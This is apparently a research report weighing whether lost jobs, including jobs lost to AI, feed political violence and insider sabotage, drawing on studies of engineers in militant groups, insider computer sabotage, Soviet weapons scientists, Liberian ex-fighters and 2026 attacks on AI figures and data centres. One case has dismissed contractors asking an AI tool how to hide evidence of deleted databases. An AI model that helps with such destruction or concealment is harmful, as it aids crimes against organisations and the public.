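Gambetta and Hertog's main explanation for the Muslim world is blocked careers. Engineering was among the hardest degrees to get into, and students won places on merit. Governments had told them that they would modernise their countries. From the 1970s, economic growth was disappointing, and the remaining public jobs often went to people with connections. In a review of the book, Cherif (2016) notes that students from poor families who had hoped to rise through education were the most disappointed. This is close to what Gurr called aspirational deprivation, in which people's expectations rise without any increase in their means of meeting them.

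Saudi Arabia provides a test because its engineers had good job prospects throughout. Engineers were not over-represented among violent Islamists there. Gambetta and Hertog found 2 engineers among 20 Saudi militants with known degree subjects. If engineers had made up 45 per cent of Saudi graduates in such groups, as they did in the full sample, the chance of a count that low would be about one in a thousand. Islamic studies, which led to few jobs, was the most common degree subject among radical Saudi graduates.

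This is some of the best evidence that blocked careers matter, but it rests on a single exception, which the researchers explained after they noticed it. Saudi Arabia differs from Egypt and Jordan in many other ways, including the prestige and number of its religious colleges. It also sent more recruits to Islamic State than any other country in the leaked forms, so good prospects for engineers did not keep its total low.

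### Personality as a rival explanation

Blocked careers cannot explain the Western cases, because Western engineers had suffered no comparable collapse in their job prospects. Violent Islamists born or raised in the West were less likely to have been to university, but engineering was again the most common subject among those who had.

Lost careers also do not easily explain the politics of the groups that engineers joined. Gambetta and Hertog found almost no engineers in far-left groups, even those with highly educated members, but a significant number in far-right groups in Germany, Russia and the United States. Among Palestinians, engineers made up 38 per cent of the graduates studied from Hamas, which is Islamist, and 12 per cent of those from the secular Fatah, although a disappointed engineer could have joined either.

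They therefore add personality as an explanation. In surveys from several countries, engineering graduates were on average more easily disgusted, more attached to their own group and keener on clear, final answers. Psychologists have linked all three traits to right-wing attitudes. Humanities graduates scored lower on these traits and were rare in Islamist and far-right groups.

Cherif finds this part of the evidence weaker, because the surveys were limited and Gambetta and Hertog do not seem to have interviewed any of the radicals they describe. The surveys measured ordinary graduates, and the traits of the average engineer may be a poor guide to the few who become violent. Cherif also objects to portraying engineers as unbending radicals. Hamadi Jebali, an engineer who spent 15 years in prison in Tunisia for alleged terrorism, later became the country's prime minister.

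Both explanations may be partly right, with blocked careers explaining why so many graduates joined Islamist movements and personality explaining why engineers in particular joined the violent ones. Doctors faced similar frustrations, but they were less over-represented in violent groups and more often found in peaceful ones. Lost careers might therefore lead people to form an opposition movement without determining how many of them turn to violence. If AI displaced one profession, the number of new attackers could depend on its members' temperament and the movements available to them, as well as on how much they had lost.

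### Status, votes and approval of violence

An unemployed engineer may have less money and less status, so the study of engineers cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Election researchers have tried to measure status directly. *The Politics of Social Status*, by Gidron and Hall, examines why support for the populist right has grown in rich democracies, especially among working-class men. It uses surveys in which people place themselves on a ladder from the bottom of society to the top. This measures subjective social status, which can fall even if a person's income does not.

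In many European countries and the United States, men without a university degree rate their social status much lower than such men did in the early 1990s, according to Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties*. Gidron and Hall argue that economic and cultural changes both contributed, as good jobs for these men became scarcer and society gave more recognition to groups it had previously ranked below them. They think this loss of status helps explain the populist vote.

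The direction of cause is uncertain, because a politician who tells working men that the elite despises them may persuade them to place themselves lower on the ladder. *Who Is Left Behind?*, a study of the same kind of voting, says that research based on people's own reports tends to support the status explanation, but that objective evidence is scant.

Gidron and Hall studied voting, which is lawful and takes little effort or risk. Millions of people have voted for populist parties without hurting anyone, and voting may give some of them an alternative to violence. The findings can show that lost status changes political behaviour, but not that it increases the number of people who want to carry out attacks.

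*Replacement thinking, status threat, and the endorsement of political violence*, a study from the University of California, Davis, deals more directly with violence but measures opinions rather than acts. It used a 2022 survey of 5,976 white Americans, 18.7 per cent of whom supported political violence in at least one scenario. Those who agreed that immigrants were replacing native-born white people were about 3.3 times as likely to support it as those who disagreed. People who had not finished high school were 1.29 times as likely to support it as others.

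The researchers inferred the threat to status from income, education and the racial segregation of each person's neighbourhood, rather than asking people in the survey whether they had lost status. A person with little education may never have had much status to lose. The belief about replacement had by far the strongest link, but that belief is itself a political opinion, so the finding is partly that people with one extreme view tend to hold another.

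Other research casts doubt on using neighbourhoods to measure status threat. *Predictors and prevalence of support for white nationalism in the United States* found that white people were no more sympathetic to white nationalism in counties with large non-white populations or a shrinking white share. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a link of any practical size. In the UC Davis study, people in more diverse communities were less likely to support violence.

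Approval of violence can also mean approval of something quite mild. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, which reports on the same 2022 survey, says respondents saw violence defined as "physical force strong enough that it could cause pain or injury", which would include a punch. If 18.7 per cent of all white American adults held such views, they would number roughly 30 million. The Secret Service found only 32 mass attacks in five years, by people of any race, in which ideology, bias or political belief played a part.

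The studies of Islamic State recruits and engineers are more relevant to the number of would-be attackers because they measure actions. The men in them had travelled to join a violent organisation or belonged to one. However, their evidence on status is indirect. The studies that measure status most directly look at voting, and nobody has yet followed people who lost status to see whether more of them became violent.

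### Too many would-be elites

Peter Turchin, a scientist who looks for mathematical patterns in history, argues that societies become unstable when more people expect elite positions than there are positions to fill. He calls this surplus elite overproduction, and says that some of those who miss out turn against the system and lead a discontented public. His model multiplies popular hardship, competition within the elite and state weakness to estimate the pressure for unrest, so a surplus of graduates has little effect where the public is content and the government is strong.

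In 2010 Turchin forecast that instability in the United States would rise and peak around 2020. The forecast became famous after the mass protests of 2020 and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. But one successful forecast is weak evidence for a theory that covers centuries, especially when many kinds of unrest would have counted as a success.

Many historians distrust Turchin's approach because it turns patchy records into numerical series and looks for cycles in a small number of cases. Elite overproduction is also hard to measure separately from the unrest it is supposed to explain, because in hindsight a graduate who rebels looks like someone who hoped to join the elite and failed. The evidence is mixed too. A glut of graduates preceded the first Palestinian uprising, but economic improvement preceded the second.

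The theory could still be useful as a warning about graduates who cannot find a first job in 2026. It predicts that they would matter mainly as organisers, who could do more by influencing others than by acting themselves. It does not predict the number of attackers, and most of the unrest it describes is riots, rebellions and civil wars.

### Reviews of risk factors

Reviews that pool many studies find that unemployment plays a small role. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?* used machine learning to reanalyse surveys and experiments from 1995 to 2025. It identified three kinds of individual characteristic that predict support for violence: political identities, psychological traits and attitudes towards the political system. Employment is not one of them. In many recent surveys, young adults were the most likely to support violence. They also changed their minds most easily in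 experiments in the United States and India. This could matter if AI mainly reduces hiring of young people.

The reanalysis found little evidence that men support political violence more than women do, although men carry out nearly all of it. An opinion survey would therefore miss one of the strongest known predictors of who attacks, and it could miss the effect of unemployment in the same way.

Wolfowicz and colleagues avoided this problem by separating radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Their review found mostly small links with employment. Reviews of this kind usually express a link as a correlation, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. Correlations can be misleading for very rare acts.

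In the invented country introduced earlier, losing work tripled a person's chance of becoming a motivated attacker. A perfect survey of all 10 million adults would still show a correlation of less than 0.001 between job loss and being an attacker, because nearly everyone who lost work was harmless. If a researcher instead compared 100 attackers with 100 other people, about 25 of the attackers and 10 of the others would have lost their work, and the correlation would be about 0.2.

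The risk is the same in both cases, and only the mix of people studied differs. Studies of radical behaviour often compare known extremists with other people, while studies of attitudes usually survey the public, so their correlations are not directly comparable. Unemployment could triple the risk of violence and still show a correlation near zero in a general survey. A correlation of 0.2 among known extremists does not mean that many unemployed people are dangerous.

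## Sabotage and attacks by aggrieved employees

An insider is a current or former employee who uses access or knowledge gained at work to do harm. The employer may already have given them the keys, passwords and training that an outside attacker would need to obtain. Workplace shootings rarely depend on such access, but computer sabotage often does, and so could an attack with a dangerous material that only a few laboratories hold.

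### Computer sabotage in the United States, 1996 to 2002

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents in which employees, former employees or contractors set out to damage an organisation through its computers, or to harm a particular person. Researchers from the U.S. Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, searched news databases, court records and Secret Service fraud cases for incidents in critical infrastructure, such as banks, government offices and telephone companies. Nearly two-thirds of the incidents were in information and telecommunications. The researchers traced each incident back from the damage to the moment when the person first thought of causing it.

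| Characteristic of the insider | Share of cases with information |
|---|---|
| Acted after a particular event or series of events | 92% |
| Had or used to have a technical job there | 86% |
| Already had a grievance | 85% |
| Wanted revenge, at least in part | 84% |
| Had worried someone by their behaviour | 80% |
| Had already left the organisation | 59% |

Nearly all the grievances concerned work. The most common trigger was losing a job (47 per cent), followed by a dispute with the employer (20 per cent) and a demotion or transfer (13 per cent). Opportunity cost explains these cases poorly, because 85 per cent of the insiders had not considered how severe the consequences might be.

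Of the roughly 29 insiders who had left their jobs before the sabotage, only two had been laid off. About 14 had been fired and 11 had resigned. One man who was laid off just before Christmas defaced his former employer's website three weeks later and then corrupted 4,000 of its prices. He went to prison for five months.

The difference between a firing and a layoff matters for AI because people who are fired have often been in conflict with their employer for some time. A system administrator at a defence manufacturer was angry that his role had shrunk, and he prepared his sabotage before the company fired him for mistreating colleagues. The damage cost more than $10 million and led the company to lay off about 80 people. His anger began when he lost importance at work, which AI could cause without putting anyone out of a job.

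Employees who lose their work to AI would mostly resemble the two who were laid off. Two is a low number, given that many technical workers lost their jobs during the study period as internet companies collapsed after 2000. But two cases are too few to show that layoffs are safe, and the way the researchers found their cases makes the number even less reliable.

### The cases that go unrecorded

Many employers never report sabotage by their own staff. The damage may be too small to prosecute, the evidence may be weak, or the employer may fear bad publicity. In the study, 90 per cent of the insiders faced criminal charges, so it mostly describes people who got caught.

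The study by Keeney and colleagues probably exaggerates the share of saboteurs with an obvious grievance. If a system fails the day after an angry dismissal, investigators know whom to suspect, but a quiet employee who causes an unexplained fault may never be suspected. The study also left out insiders who mainly wanted to make money or steal information, which made revenge look more common among insiders than it is.

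Like the research on American mass attackers, this study had no comparison group, so the 85 per cent figure does not measure how much a grievance raises the risk. The study is more useful for prevention, because it found that in 31 per cent of cases someone else, usually a colleague, knew something about the insider's plans or actions. Employers therefore had some chance to intervene in those cases.

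### Two dismissed contractors

In February 2025, brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter lost their jobs at a company in Washington, D.C. that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies. Within minutes, one of them began deleting government databases. Both had gone to prison after pleading guilty to computer crimes in 2015. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man*, the company fired them in an online meeting after it discovered Sohaib's conviction.

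According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), Sohaib tried and failed to get back into the company's network after it had closed his account. Muneeb's connection still worked, and he deleted about 96 databases in less than an hour. Many of them held freedom-of-information records and investigative files.

Prosecutors allege that the brothers asked an AI tool for help when they did not know the necessary commands. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, Muneeb deleted a Department of Homeland Security database and, about a minute later, asked the tool how to hide evidence.

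Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud in April 2026. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The court had scheduled Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026 but does not name the brother.

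The AI tool probably made only a small difference. Both men had experience of computer crime, and the deletions depended on a connection that the company had failed to cut off. The case is also weak evidence that losing a job leads people to commit crimes, because the brothers had taken the password of a member of the public from a government database more than two weeks before their dismissal.

The brothers' case is better evidence about access. They lost their jobs in the same meeting and had similar backgrounds, but only the one whose connection still worked could delete anything. Access was just as important in the older study. Employers had given about nine in ten of the insiders administrator rights or other special access on hiring them, and 61 per cent used only fairly simple methods. In about a quarter of cases, the employer had not closed a former employee's account.

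A few insiders can therefore add as much risk as many outsiders. Suppose that 1 in 100 outsiders who wanted to damage a particular network could do it, compared with half of the insiders. One more motivated insider would then lead to as many successful attacks as 50 more motivated outsiders. If AI tripled the outsiders' chances and left the insiders' unchanged, one insider would still be equivalent to about 17 outsiders. Closing former employees' accounts promptly takes little effort and reduces this advantage, but they still have their knowledge of the network.

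### The anthrax letters of 2001

The main suspect in the anthrax attacks had rare skills as well as access to anthrax. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had sent the letters and had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so the case never went to trial.

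According to the Justice Department, Ivins had spent his career of more than 20 years on an anthrax vaccine programme that was failing. Critics questioned the vaccine's potency and alleged that it had contributed to illness among 1991 Gulf War veterans. Ivins feared that the programme would be shut down, but it suddenly revived after the attacks.

If this account is right, the attacker still had a job and a salary but feared losing his life's work, and the attacks made that work seem necessary again. This fits a threat to status better than a shortage of money, and suggests that the danger can come before any job loss. However, the motive is partly guesswork. According to PBS's *Government Details How Anthrax Investigation Led to Army Scientist*, the prosecutor Jeffrey Taylor described the threat to the vaccine programme as one theory. Investigators also pointed to serious mental health problems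 and to obsessions unrelated to vaccines.

The scientific evidence is less certain than the Justice Department suggested. Investigators said they had conclusively traced the spores to a batch that Ivins had created and maintained. At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the methods behind this claim. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the committee found genetic similarities consistent with the FBI's conclusion. It also found that investigators had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same genetic changes arising independently, and that their data did not rule out other sources.

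The committee made no finding on whether Ivins was guilty. Besides the genetics, the evidence against him included his unexplained late nights in the laboratory before each mailing. His lawyer, Paul Kemp, told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*) that there was no evidence Ivins had done anything. Rush Holt, a congressman from the part of New Jersey where the letters were mailed, doubted that the FBI's evidence would stand up in court.

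Investigators had earlier suspected Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same institute and had access to the same strain of anthrax. Their interest in him became widely known in 2002, but they later ruled him out because he had never had access to the particular batch. Investigators can use skill and access to narrow a list of suspects, but innocent colleagues often have both.

Very few people could carry out attacks that require such rare expertise. Suppose 10,000 people had the skill and access for a particular kind of attack. At the invented rate of 2 motivated attackers per million, the expected number among them would be 0.02, and tripling the rate would raise it to only 0.06. Layoffs in this group would probably not produce an attacker, but they could still be a serious concern because a single attacker with these abilities could do far more harm than most.

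### Refusing to use AI and sabotaging it

Employees who dislike their employer's plans for AI can respond in much milder ways than sabotage, such as refusing to use a tool, making little effort with it, or keeping what they know to themselves. In a 2025 survey commissioned by Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, 31 per cent of employees said they were sabotaging their company's AI strategy. This figure is widely repeated, but it doesn't separate sabotage from refusal, because Writer's own example of sabotage was refusing to use AI tools or their output.

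Refusing to use a tool is closer to a strike than to machine breaking. It may slow a project, but it doesn't destroy anything, and the employee may simply think the tool does the job badly. The study by Keeney and colleagues included only insiders who had misused access in a way that affected the security of an organisation's data, systems or daily operations. A survey that counts refusal as sabotage cannot show how many employees have misused access in this way.

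Poor cooperation sometimes comes before sabotage. One technician in the study told his employer he would do a task "with very little effort and no attention to detail". He later resigned, and several weeks after that deleted the company's entire billing system. But many unhappy employees say such things and never damage anything.

Keeney and colleagues recommend formal grievance procedures because people who feel heard may have less reason to retaliate, but they did not test whether such procedures work. Well-documented cases of employees damaging AI systems to protect their jobs are hard to find, though some may have gone unrecorded because companies are reluctant to report sabotage.

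### Displaced workers and disillusioned developers

AI could create two kinds of aggrieved insider. One is the displaced worker, who knows the employer's buildings or computers and has lost a job to AI or watched it take over the skilled part of the job. The other is the disillusioned AI developer, who helped build the technology but now believes that it is catastrophically dangerous and that nobody in authority will stop it in time.

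The evidence that workers displaced by AI would carry out attacks is indirect. Former employees do sabotage the organisations they worked for, but few of the known saboteurs had been laid off, and none of the cases from 1996 to 2002 involved modern AI. A fire in April 2026 at a Kimberly-Clark distribution centre in Ontario, California, is a more recent example of the harm one worker could do. It caused an estimated $500 million in damage, and federal prosecutors accuse a warehouse worker of starting it while filming himself complaining about low pay. Automation threatens many warehouse jobs, but he did not mention AI.

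No AI developer is known to have committed or planned violence because of fears about the technology. Several senior employees have resigned from AI companies over safety. The closest precedents for going further than resigning are Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who leaked secret US government documents because they believed the government was doing wrong, but did not attack anyone.

Employees of an AI developer might do something worse than leak information, because a leak helps only if the public and the government have time to respond. Someone who expects an irreversible disaster soon might see no point in a leak and try to stop the work directly. This is speculative. The same person could also campaign or give evidence to lawmakers, and might expect violence to discredit the cause.

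A developer who turns to sabotage out of fear for humanity does not need to have lost a job, so job losses from AI would not add to the number of such people unless AI also displaced the developers themselves. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether a developer was acting out of that fear or out of anger at being replaced.

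## Paid work for Soviet weapons scientists and Liberian ex-fighters

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons scientists went months without pay. Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to hostile states or terrorists, and from 1994 paid thousands of the scientists to do civilian research. In Liberia, where civil war ended in 2003, a charity later offered farm training to former fighters who were living off illegal mining and rubber tapping. Both groups had dangerous skills that no longer earned them a living and might have attracted foreign recruiters, though the groups had little else in common.

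Both programmes relied on the idea that people with other paid work are less likely to accept a recruiter's offer. The charity in Liberia assigned places by lottery, so researchers could measure the programme's effect. Nobody ran a similar test of the programme for Soviet scientists, but their expertise could have contributed to far greater harm.

### How many scientists, and how far their pay fell

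GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, estimates that there were 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists when the Soviet Union collapsed. Perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 of them knew the most sensitive details of nuclear weapons.

Nuclear specialists had lived well by Soviet standards. Most worked in closed cities that were left off maps, and in return they got higher pay, better food and free housing. By the mid-1990s a mid-level researcher at a Russian institute typically earned about $100 a month, according to the National Academies. In 1996 the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre killed himself. PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, attributes his death to despair that his employees had not been paid for more than five months.

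Conditions were still poor in 1999, when the sociologist Valentin Tikhonov surveyed staff in five nuclear cities and at three missile enterprises. *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001) reports that more than 62 per cent of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month. Of the experts there, 58 per cent had taken second jobs and 89 per cent said their living conditions had worsened since 1992.

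Most of the scientists still had their jobs, however. Russia's nuclear weapons complex employed about 125,000 people in early 2001, compared with 150,000 or more in Soviet times. The scientists are therefore a better guide to the effects of skilled people losing income and status than to the effects of mass layoffs.

### Civilian research at $20 a day

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It began funding research in 1994, and a smaller centre in Kyiv followed a year later. Teams of scientists proposed projects such as developing cancer drugs, making reactors safer and cleaning up pollution. US officials generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team, and they checked that the work had no military use. They turned down a proposal for a rocket that would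 launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads.

The centres paid scientists directly into their personal bank accounts. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day tax free, about five times the average Russian wage. The money also covered computers, laboratory supplies, travel to conferences and part of the institutes' heating and electricity bills. By March 2001 donors had put $328 million into projects at the two centres, about half of it from the United States.

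Most of the work was part-time. In 1999 about 17,800 people spent an average of 63 days each on the Moscow centre's projects and shared $22.6 million, or about $1,270 each. That was more than two years' salary for someone earning less than $50 a month. The cost to donors was low for a security programme. The centre's *Fact Sheet* puts research grants up to December 2017 at $569.4 million for more than 76,000 scientists, or roughly $7,500 each.

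The programme reached only a minority of the senior scientists at any one time. In 2000, about 6,500 worked on US-funded projects, between 9 and 22 per cent of the estimated total. Three-quarters of them spent four and a half months or less on the projects that year, and GAO found that US officials knew little about what they did for the rest of it. Most still belonged to weapons institutes, and the National Academies noted that they might be continuing weapons research there. Four biological institutes run by Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal to the Moscow centre.

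Paying scientists may also have helped preserve the skills that worried the donors. Officials at ten weapons institutes said that a similar programme, run by the US Department of Energy, helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. That programme was also poorly targeted. More than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists in the projects GAO examined claimed no weapons experience.

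### Willingness to work for a hostile state

Deborah Yarsike Ball, a security analyst, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, asked Russian scientists whether they would work for a state such as North Korea. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* describes their survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. The nuclear ministry refused access to its sites, so Ball and Gerber surveyed scientists who worked elsewhere, in fields that could relate to weapons. Half of the respondents had received Western grants.

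| Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in nuclear cities (Tikhonov) | Would like to work outside Russia | 14% |
| Experts at missile enterprises (Tikhonov) | Would work in another country's military complex | 21% |
| All scientists (Ball and Gerber) | Would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work | 21% |
| Scientists with a Western grant (Ball and Gerber) | Same | 12% |
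| Scientists without one (Ball and Gerber) | Same | 25% |

Ball concluded that "the programs work". The gap between 12 and 25 per cent is large, but nobody assigned the grants at random, so it does not show how much of the gap the grants caused. Scientists with Western colleagues and good English were probably more likely to get a grant, and they may already have been less interested in moving to Iran. Scientists with Western grants were less willing to go than those with only Russian grants, which makes it less likely that scientific ability explains the whole gap. But people who hope for another Western grant have a reason to give a reassuring answer, and the programme that Ball and Gerber were evaluating paid for their survey. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because equal groups at 12 and 25 per cent would average 18.5 per cent, not 21.

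The question also covered work that didn't involve weapons, since it asked scientists about moving to one of these countries to work in their own field. Those who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to go than the rest.

### Known transfers of people and knowledge

Tikhonov's study describes only one known attempt by a large group to leave for a country of this kind. In 1992, missile experts from the city of Miass boarded a plane in Moscow for North Korea, but the authorities took them off at the last minute. According to unconfirmed reports in 2000, three experts from a former Soviet country had joined the Taliban.

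The best-documented individual is Vyacheslav Danilenko, who worked in Iran from 1996 to 2002. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a detonation system usable in a nuclear weapon. Albright, Brannan and colleagues link this expert to Danilenko in *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?*. He had spent almost thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons centre. Gorwitz writes in *Vyacheslav Danilenko Background Research and Proliferation Concerns* that he worked there on the kind of inward explosion that sets off a nuclear bomb. Danilenko told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that he had never been a nuclear scientist, but he did not deny lecturing in Iran on explosions.

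Weapons knowledge could also spread abroad without any scientist emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a growing number of foreign students learning weapons-related subjects at institutions in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranians at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. The teachers on such courses already had jobs, so finding work for unemployed scientists would not have prevented the teaching.

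These cases are few compared with the number of scientists who told surveys they would move. If 21 per cent of even 30,000 senior scientists had been willing, that would have been 6,300 people. Sixty secret transfers, far more than anyone has documented, would be only about 1 per cent of that number. Saying yes to a survey is easy, but moving to North Korea means finding a contact, getting past the security services and perhaps never coming home. In 1999 only a third of the nuclear specialists and a fifth of the missile experts who wanted to work abroad were looking for a job there.

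This also limits what we can infer from the lower willingness among grant holders. If grants changed the minds only of people who would never have gone, willingness could halve while the number of transfers stayed the same.

### Why so few cases came to light

The grants started too late to explain the small number of cases on their own. In mid-1992, 46 per cent of staff surveyed at nuclear weapons facilities were interested in working abroad, but the Moscow centre did not fund its first project until 1994. Those two years should have produced the most transfers. By 1999 interest had fallen to 14 per cent or less, although the centre had reached only a minority of scientists and many were still badly paid. The grants may also have helped scientists who did not receive one, since hoping for a grant gave them a reason to stay, but nobody measured this.

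Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, writes that few Soviet scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Others moved to Israel, Germany or the United States, which were far more attractive than Iran. If displaced experts have acceptable alternatives, a hostile state must offer much more than a living wage to recruit them.

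Loyalty probably mattered too. Most of the scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey felt strongly responsible for how others used their research, and most favoured controls on weapons researchers working abroad. But while 59 per cent of the nuclear specialists surveyed in 1999 rejected Iraq as a place to work, only 24 per cent rejected Iran and 16 per cent North Korea.

The state also watched these people closely. Russia restricted foreign travel for anyone who knew state secrets, few residents of the closed cities had foreign contacts, and officials stopped the one group known to have tried to leave at the airport. Surveillance works less well at stopping scientists from sharing knowledge through lectures, faxes or phone calls.

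A shortage of buyers is a weaker explanation. Iranian officials reportedly offered Russian biologists up to $5,000 a month, when some scientists earned less than a hundredth of that. However, a government that hired one scientist might still have lacked most of what it needed to make a biological weapon. NCEEER's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* argues that making one depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through experience and cannot fully write down.

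Some cases surely remain hidden. The IAEA published its findings about the foreign expert nine years after Danilenko left Iran. Investigators could easily have missed other short visits and private consultations, but someone would almost certainly have noticed if hundreds of senior scientists had moved to North Korea or Iran. Most likely, few people went and an unknown number gave occasional help. Travel controls, loyalty and better alternatives explain this at least as well as the grants do.

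### Farm training for Liberian ex-fighters

The evidence that other work changes what people do is much better for Liberia. *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) reports a randomised trial with more than 1,100 men, most of them former fighters. The men worked in illegal mines or on rubber plantations that they and others had occupied. The authorities worried about these places partly because the men there often stayed in touch with their old commanders.

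A charity, Action on Armed Violence, offered some of the men, chosen by lottery, several months of residential farm training and counselling. It then helped them settle in a community and promised them tools and supplies worth about $125. Some of the men who were offered a place never turned up, so Blattman and Annan compared everyone who had been offered one with everyone who had not, and scaled up the difference to estimate the effect on those who took part.

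Fourteen months after the programme ended, these men were farming more and earning about $12 a month more than they would have without it. They spent about a fifth less time on illegal work, but few gave it up completely. Training without the tools and supplies seems to have had little effect.

### Recruitment for the war in Côte d'Ivoire

After a disputed election in November 2010, war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, and both sides looked for experienced Liberian fighters. This gave Blattman and Annan an unplanned chance to study real recruitment. Their interviewers asked the men whether they had talked to a commander, attended secret meetings about the war or made plans to go to Côte d'Ivoire, and whether they would fight for various sums of money. Men who had taken part in the programme reported less interest in fighting and less involvement with recruiters.

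The war was short and very few of the men went to fight, so the trial cannot show that the programme reduced the number of fighters. Attending a secret meeting is stronger evidence than a stated opinion because it takes effort and some risk. But the men reported their own attendance, and those who had received free training may have wanted to please the interviewers.

The largest reductions in illegal work and interest in the war were among men who were still waiting for part of their package. A supply problem had held up their tools and supplies, and they expected a cash payment later instead. This would be surprising if money discouraged fighting only by making people better off, because these men had received less than the others.

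Opportunity cost may explain this. Suppose a recruiter offers a man three months of fighting, which he values at $350 after allowing for the danger. He earns $100 a month at home, so leaving would cost him $300, and he goes. If he also expects a $75 payment that he can collect only by staying, leaving would cost him $375, and he stays. If the charity had instead paid him the $75 last month and he had spent it, leaving would cost him only $300, and he would go. Money he invests in a farm falls between these cases, because it raises what he can earn by staying.

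This part of the result is less certain than the rest, because the lottery did not determine whose supplies arrived late. The men who were waiting may have differed from the others or feared that the charity would hear about any contact with recruiters. Their restraint might also have ended once they had the cash, much as the effect of unemployment insurance in Brazil ended when the payments stopped.

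### Payments as prevention

The Liberian trial supports giving people whom armed groups might hire both training and the means to use it, and spreading payments over time so that they always have future payments to lose. The payments can be small where legal wages are low. An engineer in a rich country who lost a job to AI would need far more money, and might care more about having skilled work than about the payment.

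The Soviet scientists' case supports acting quickly and including people who still have a job but are losing pay. It is also a reason to fund work that moves people away from dangerous research, since money that keeps a weapons institute open can help it train new specialists. It is unknown whether the grants prevented any transfers, although preventing even one could have justified their cost.

Both programmes competed with recruiters who might have hired the same people. A lone attacker usually has no recruiter, and the main suspect in the anthrax letter attacks had a laboratory job at the time. Neither programme tested whether the prospect of a future payment would deter someone who wants revenge or believes in a cause.

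## Attacks and threats against AI companies, officials and data centres in 2026

In 2026 people attacked or threatened a research institute, the head of an AI company and local officials who had supported data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI systems. These incidents suggest that hostility to AI can already lead to violence. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of job losses, because no known suspect is publicly reported to have lost work to AI.

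### From Indianapolis to Montreal

Just before 1 a.m. on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city-county councillor, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were inside but unhurt. Officials had approved a data centre in Gibson's district days earlier, according to *‘No Data Centers’* (2026) from MCAC, Maryland's intelligence-sharing centre. Opposition to data centres was already widespread in the county, but Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) describes the shooting as the first time it had turned violent. CBS News reported in April that police had not identified a suspect, and no arrest is publicly known.

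At about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It set a driveway gate on fire but injured nobody. Courthouse News reports that prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of travelling to California to kill Altman, throwing the firebomb, and then trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters with a chair.

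ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the suspect allegedly told security guards he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. He was also allegedly carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. According to investigators, he had warned online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

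Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. The charges carry 19 years to life, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman’s California home*. He also faces federal charges of possessing an unregistered firearm, which in US law includes firebombs, and of destroying property with explosives. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and later said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis. In July both cases were still open, and a judge set a preliminary hearing in the state case for 19 August.

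On 12 April, San Francisco police arrested two more people after someone allegedly fired a shot towards Altman's home. The police suspected them of negligently firing a gun, which leaves open whether they meant to attack anyone. Their motive, if they had one, is not public.

The best-documented threats to an AI company's staff are those allegedly made at OpenAI's headquarters. In *A Silent Escalation*, the political violence researcher Lubrano (2026) writes that AI researchers have also faced threats, and quotes an online comment that attacks like the one on Altman's home "should be a nightly occurrence".

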